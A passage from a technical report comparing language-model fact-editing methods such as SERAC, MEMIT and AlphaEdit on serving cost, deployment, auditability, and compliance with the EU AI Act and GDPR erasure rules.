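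The calculation covers only machine time. Users wait almost a second longer for each answer with SCR, whereas nobody has to wait while AlphaEdit makes an edit. However, an operator who removes an edit by replaying the rest must spend the 14 seconds again on each replayed edit.

Most of SCR's extra time probably comes from running the eight-billion-parameter model twice, first to confirm which statement is relevant and then to answer. Searching accounts for less of it, since going from 100 stored statements to 1,000 added only 0.08 seconds, and retrieving ten statements instead of three added another 0.06. If a small classifier confirmed relevance instead and added 5 milliseconds, as SERAC's did for questions outside the scope, the break-even point would be very different, at about 2,800 queries per edit. That estimate combines measurements from different models and hardware, so it only indicates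 the scale. It also leaves out the time the model needs to read a retrieved statement.

### Batching, caching and long prompts

A busy server processes many queries together, so a query that takes 0.92 seconds longer shares the GPU with others during that time. If ten queries could share the GPU without slowing each other down, SCR's extra machine time would fall to about 0.09 seconds per query and the break-even point would rise to about 150 queries per edit, although each user would still wait the extra 0.92 seconds.

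Batching edits lowers the break-even point. AlphaEdit can write several facts in one update, which spreads the matrix calculation over all of them, although it still has to search for a value for each fact. If batching halved the time per edit, about eight queries would be enough to recover that time.

Caching helps both methods. A server can save and reuse the model's internal states for an opening that many prompts share, such as SCR's instructions. The model still has to process the retrieved statements, because they differ between queries. The server can also save complete answers to common questions and return them without running the model. But then the operator has to clear the affected answers after every edit, or users will keep getting the old answer, "Olaf Scholz". After a weight edit, the operator also has to clear the saved internal states, because the old weights produced them.

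Long prompts can cost more than a second call to the model. Nafee and colleagues timed three in-context editors on two models:

| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the new fact | 1.99 s | 2.42 s |
| IKE, with all its demonstrations | 6.52 s | 6.75 s |
| DR-IKE, with fewer demonstrations | 3.81 s | 4.21 s |

They used a slower GPU than Ren and colleagues, so the figures can be compared only within each column. DR-IKE, which drops unhelpful demonstrations, took about 40% less time than IKE but still nearly twice as long as using the single sentence.

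A long document pasted in with a question can also slow SCR down, because its model may have to read the document twice. The overhead is proportionally smaller for long replies, because choosing a statement takes the same time regardless of the reply's length. With 50-token replies, SCR takes 0.92 seconds longer than AlphaEdit, an increase of about 111%. With 500-token replies, the same 0.92 seconds would add about 11%, if writing time grows in proportion to length.

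### Shipping one file

The practical argument for weight editing is that it changes only the numbers in the model file. Markowitz and colleagues stress that the architecture and code stay the same, so any system built for the original model can run the edited one without modification. An operator can send a customer one file, and the customer can run it offline with standard software.

Markowitz and colleagues point out that somebody has to set up MeLLo's retrieval database, and that each question then requires several calls to the database and the model. They add that a system like MeLLo changes how the model behaves on tasks other than answering questions. This objection hardly applies to SERAC, but an operator still has to install its cache and two extra networks.

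The argument assumes access to the weights, which, as Nafee and colleagues note, customers of many commercial models don't have.

### Serving a memory beside many copies

Large services run many copies of a model at once. Suppose an operator has 50 copies of Llama-2-7B and wants all of them to name Friedrich Merz as Germany's chancellor. After a weight edit, each copy has to load new weights. The full file is about 14 GB, but the operator could send only the changed matrices. In Wang and colleagues' setup for this model, MEMIT edits five layers, and the changed matrices total about 450 MB. Until every copy has loaded them, the answer a user gets depends on which copy handles the request.

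With a text memory in one central store, the operator writes a single line of about 3 KB, and every copy of the model can use it for the next query. However, every query depends on the store. If it stops responding, the operator has to choose between returning an error and letting the base model answer alone, which brings back every answer the edits had replaced. Giving each copy its own store removes that dependence, but the stores' contents can then differ, so the operator has to check that they all hold the same lines.

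Adaptor editors such as GRACE and WISE add little time per query but need changes inside the model's code. When a server batches queries, the edited layer has to treat some queries in a batch differently from others. Engineers have to add this handling to the serving software and maintain it when that software changes.

A text memory is easier to share between models, such as a chat model, a smaller model and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. Writing 1,000 edits into ten models the size of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 39 hours at AlphaEdit's speed, and an operator would have to repeat the work for each new base model. One text store could serve all ten, though the prompts might need adjusting for each. If customers need different corrections, a text memory needs only a separate list for each customer, while weight editing needs a separate set of edited matrices.

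## What evidence would an audit of an edited model need?

An audit file contains the records and test results that let an outsider check an edited model without relying on the operator's word. Suppose an operator has corrected the name of Germany's chancellor in two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, using a SERAC record in one and a MEMIT update in the other. Both files need the same seven items:

| Item | SERAC record | MEMIT update |
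|---|---|---|
| Hash of the base model | By design: the weights in use still match the developer's release | Extra work: keep the original file and record the hashes before and after the edit |
| Requested change, with author, date and source | By design for the line "Who is the chancellor of Germany? Friedrich Merz"; extra work for the rest | Extra work: the weights contain none of this in readable form |
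| Editor version and settings | Extra work: hashes of the classifier and counterfactual model, and the threshold of 0.5 | Extra work: code version, layers, λ, Wikipedia key statistics, random openings and every other fact in the batch |
| Rebuild test | By design: load the saved files and compare hashes | Extra work: repeat every update on the original weights |
| Scope tests | Extra work | Extra work |
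| Log of which record answered each query | Extra work, but only to save what the router already computes | Cannot supply |
| Removal test | By design: delete the line and test again | Extra work: repeat the updates without this fact |

An audit needs the source of the requested change, because a false edit can also have an author and a date. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep information between tasks, defines the provenance of a stored item as its source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. For the chancellor edit, the source could be the German parliament's record of the vote on 6 May 2025.

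For MEMIT, the rebuild test is probably the most valuable evidence. If an auditor applies the logged updates to the developer's release and gets the same hash as the deployed weights, the log accounts for every change since that release. Rounding on GPUs can differ slightly between runs, so the hashes may not match even when the log is complete. In that case, the auditor can rebuild the model twice and check whether the deployed weights differ from the rebuilt ones by more than the two rebuilds differ from each other.

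The rebuild test is easier to run on SERAC but proves less. The auditor can reproduce the system by loading the saved files, but their hashes don't show what the classifier and counterfactual model learned when the operator trained them. To check this, the auditor would have to repeat the training from the recorded data and settings.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, also rate external memory highest for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model lowest for auditability and deletion. But memory inside the model, as they define it, includes both adapters and edited weights. That category is too broad for auditing edits, because an operator can delete a SoLA adapter exactly but can't exactly delete a fact from a MEMIT batch.

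For the removal test, an auditor can adapt Raeesi and Roed's three conditions: record present, record deleted, and memory switched off. They checked after each deletion that no equivalent record remained, and saved the records that each search returned. Direct questions recovered 9.9% of the deleted answers and fill-in-the-blank prompts recovered 6.1%, so the test should use several kinds of prompt. MEMIT has no external memory to switch off, so the auditor compares the edited model with the original and with one rebuilt without the edit.

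Whether a result passes the audit depends on why the operator removed the edit. If the model answers "Olaf Scholz" again after the operator withdraws the chancellor edit, the removal has worked. But if the edit hid a person's address, the return of that address would be a data leak.

### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose an auditor asks *n* independent questions and the edited model answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

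$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit runs n tests and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. With 300 tests and no failures, the bound is just under 1%. A single failure in those 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures.

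The tests have to be independent. Sixty questions, each asked in five wordings, make 300 prompts, but if the wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 3/60, or 5%.

The bound also holds only for the kind of queries the auditor sampled. Suppose an editor fails on 14.5% of hard questions, the rate at which SERAC's classifier missed them, and never fails on easy ones. If only 1% of the test questions are hard, there is about a 65% chance that all 300 tests will pass. The failure rate is then below 1% on the test distribution, but if a third of users' questions are hard, nearly 5% of their answers will be wrong. The bound doesn't apply to someone who searches for a prompt that brings the old answer back, because that person isn't sampling from the test distribution.

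Pooling many edits can hide failures too. If the auditor spreads 300 questions evenly over 1,000 edits and concludes that the failure rate is below 1%, nine of the edits could still fail every time. To make a separate claim about each edit, the auditor would need 300 questions per edit, or 300,000 in total.

These limits apply to SERAC as much as to MEMIT. An auditor can read SERAC's stored line, but a neural network determines which queries the line applies to, and nobody can list every query that this network would score at 0.5 or higher. In the MEMIT model, the whole network determines which queries the edit affects.

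Test results stay valid longer for SERAC than for MEMIT. When the operator adds another edit to SERAC's memory, the auditor only has to score it against the saved test queries and repeat the tests for queries the router would now match to it. Another MEMIT update changes the weights that process every query, so the auditor has to rerun every test.

### What a router log explains

For each query, a SERAC log could record the highest-scoring line, its score, the version of the cache and the model that answered. Two entries might look like this, with invented scores:

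| Query | Highest score | Model that answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023? | 0.60 | counterfactual model | Friedrich Merz |
| Who heads the government in Berlin? | 0.41 | base model | Olaf Scholz |

Both log entries accurately describe what the system did, but both answers are wrong. The router used the edit for a question outside its scope in the first case and failed to use it for a question inside its scope in the second. The auditor can detect these errors only by comparing the log with a separate judgment of which questions the edit should cover.

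An auditor can still use the log to find errors, starting with queries that scored close to 0.5, where the router is most likely to be wrong. Errors found this way don't give an overall failure rate, because the auditor chose those queries for being difficult. When the log shows that no line applied, the auditor knows that the answer came from the base model alone. MEMIT provides no such evidence for any query.

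### What the EU AI Act requires

None of the AI Act provisions discussed here mentions model editing. The Act's main documentation and logging duties apply to high-risk systems. A chatbot that answers questions about German politics would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool that used the same model to rank job applicants would.

These duties aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Adding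 a SERAC cache to a product looks more like a design change than adding an entry to an existing one, but the regulation doesn't address either case.

*Annex IV*, on the European Commission's website, lists the documentation requirements. Providers must describe how the current version relates to earlier ones, how they modified any pre-trained system, and what relevant changes they made during the system's life. They must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Much of the audit file would fit under these headings. But the annex doesn't require an entry for each edit, a hash of the weights or a rebuild test, so a provider might summarize 1,000 edits in a paragraph.

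*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. *Record-keeping*, a guide to the article, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. The article is more specific for remote biometric identification, where logs must include which database the system searched and which input produced a match. These logs resemble a router log, but no such rule covers language models. An operator using MEMIT could presumably comply by logging queries and answers, even if it could not tell which edit produced an answer.

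A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect that compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, a system modified in this way should count as new and undergo a new assessment. There is an exception for systems that keep learning automatically, if the provider determined the changes in advance and had them assessed. An edit that an engineer makes by hand doesn't fit this exception well, so the provider would do better to rely on the definition and plan for edits in the initial assessment.

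*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), likewise treats the initial assessment as the reference point. According to the paper, an update covered by a declared change plan is unlikely to be a substantial modification, but the paper leaves open how to treat routine retraining or a newer underlying model. As of June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject.

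A plan for SERAC could specify the format of new lines, who may approve them and which tests they must pass. A plan for MEMIT would also need to limit the number of updates, since a procedure that works for 500 edits can destroy the model by 1,000. Even a planned change can cause problems in other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, an update to a hospital's surgical risk tool stays within its plan but may worsen the performance of a second vendor's warning system, which uses the risk scores.

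Under the European Union's amended rules, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider, and the original provider must then supply technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted access for testing. This could help a customer who has edited the weights obtain the evidence for an audit file.

### What data protection law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds. Velli (2024) notes that unlawful processing is one of these grounds, in a commentary on an opinion by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

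The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) finds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in an AI model's parameters, even though the model usually contains no separate records of people. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. The assessment must consider every means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

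This standard is hard to meet for an edit that hides an address. SERAC leaves the address in the base weights, and with MEMIT the operator would have to show that methods such as MEMENTO's learned prefixes can't recover it. Passing a test of 300 ordinary questions would not show that either edit meets the standard.

The opinion's list of additional safeguards includes "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data", the closest it comes to discussing model editing. The EDPB presents these safeguards as going beyond what the law requires, and doesn't state that suppression satisfies a request for erasure. It also suggests letting people report that a model has output their data and explain how to reproduce the result. An auditor could add the prompts from these reports to the removal test.

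### Keeping a history and deleting from it

A tamper-evident log links its entries so that nobody can change an old one unnoticed. Typically, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1},\, \text{entry}_i)$$

If an operator deletes or alters entry 412, its hash and every later hash no longer match. This helps an auditor detect tampering, but it is a problem if entry 412 contains an address that the operator has a duty to erase. The audit file may contain that address in several places: the original request, users' logged questions, old checkpoints, and the removal test, which must include the address to check whether the model still gives it.

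Ding and colleagues' five requirements for systems with lasting memory include both that deletions propagate and that provenance survives. Article 17 exempts data that the operator is legally required to keep, and the European Union's new rules let the Commission's AI Office order some operators to retain documents. But Article 12 doesn't specify which data to log, so it would be hard to argue that it requires keeping somebody's full address.

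There are several technical ways to reduce the conflict:

- Keep the text outside the chain. The chain contains only a hash of the entry combined with a long random number, called a salt. To erase the entry, the operator deletes the text and the salt, and the chain still verifies. Without a salt, somebody could hash every address in a city and look for a match.
- Encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when a deletion request arrives. This also covers backup copies of the log, but only if no copy of the key survives and the encryption remains secure.
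- Let an authorized person replace an entry with a signed note that it was erased. Auditors then have to trust that person not to remove inconvenient entries as well.
- Delete old parts of the log after a fixed period and keep a signed copy of the last hash. This limits how long the data survives, but may be too slow for an individual request.

The official texts discussed here don't endorse any of these methods for records of model edits. Keeping the text outside the chain seems the best starting point, because the operator can then erase it while the log still shows that an edit took place and when.

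The operator can delete one line from SERAC's memory, along with its log entry, and an auditor can still verify all the others. With MEMIT, an auditor needs the prompt and answer of every edit to rebuild the deployed weights, so the rebuild test no longer works for those weights once the operator erases one of these records. The operator can make the test work again by rebuilding the model without that edit and deploying the new version, but then has to repeat the scope tests. If the erased edit was the one hiding the address, removing it may also make the model give the address again.
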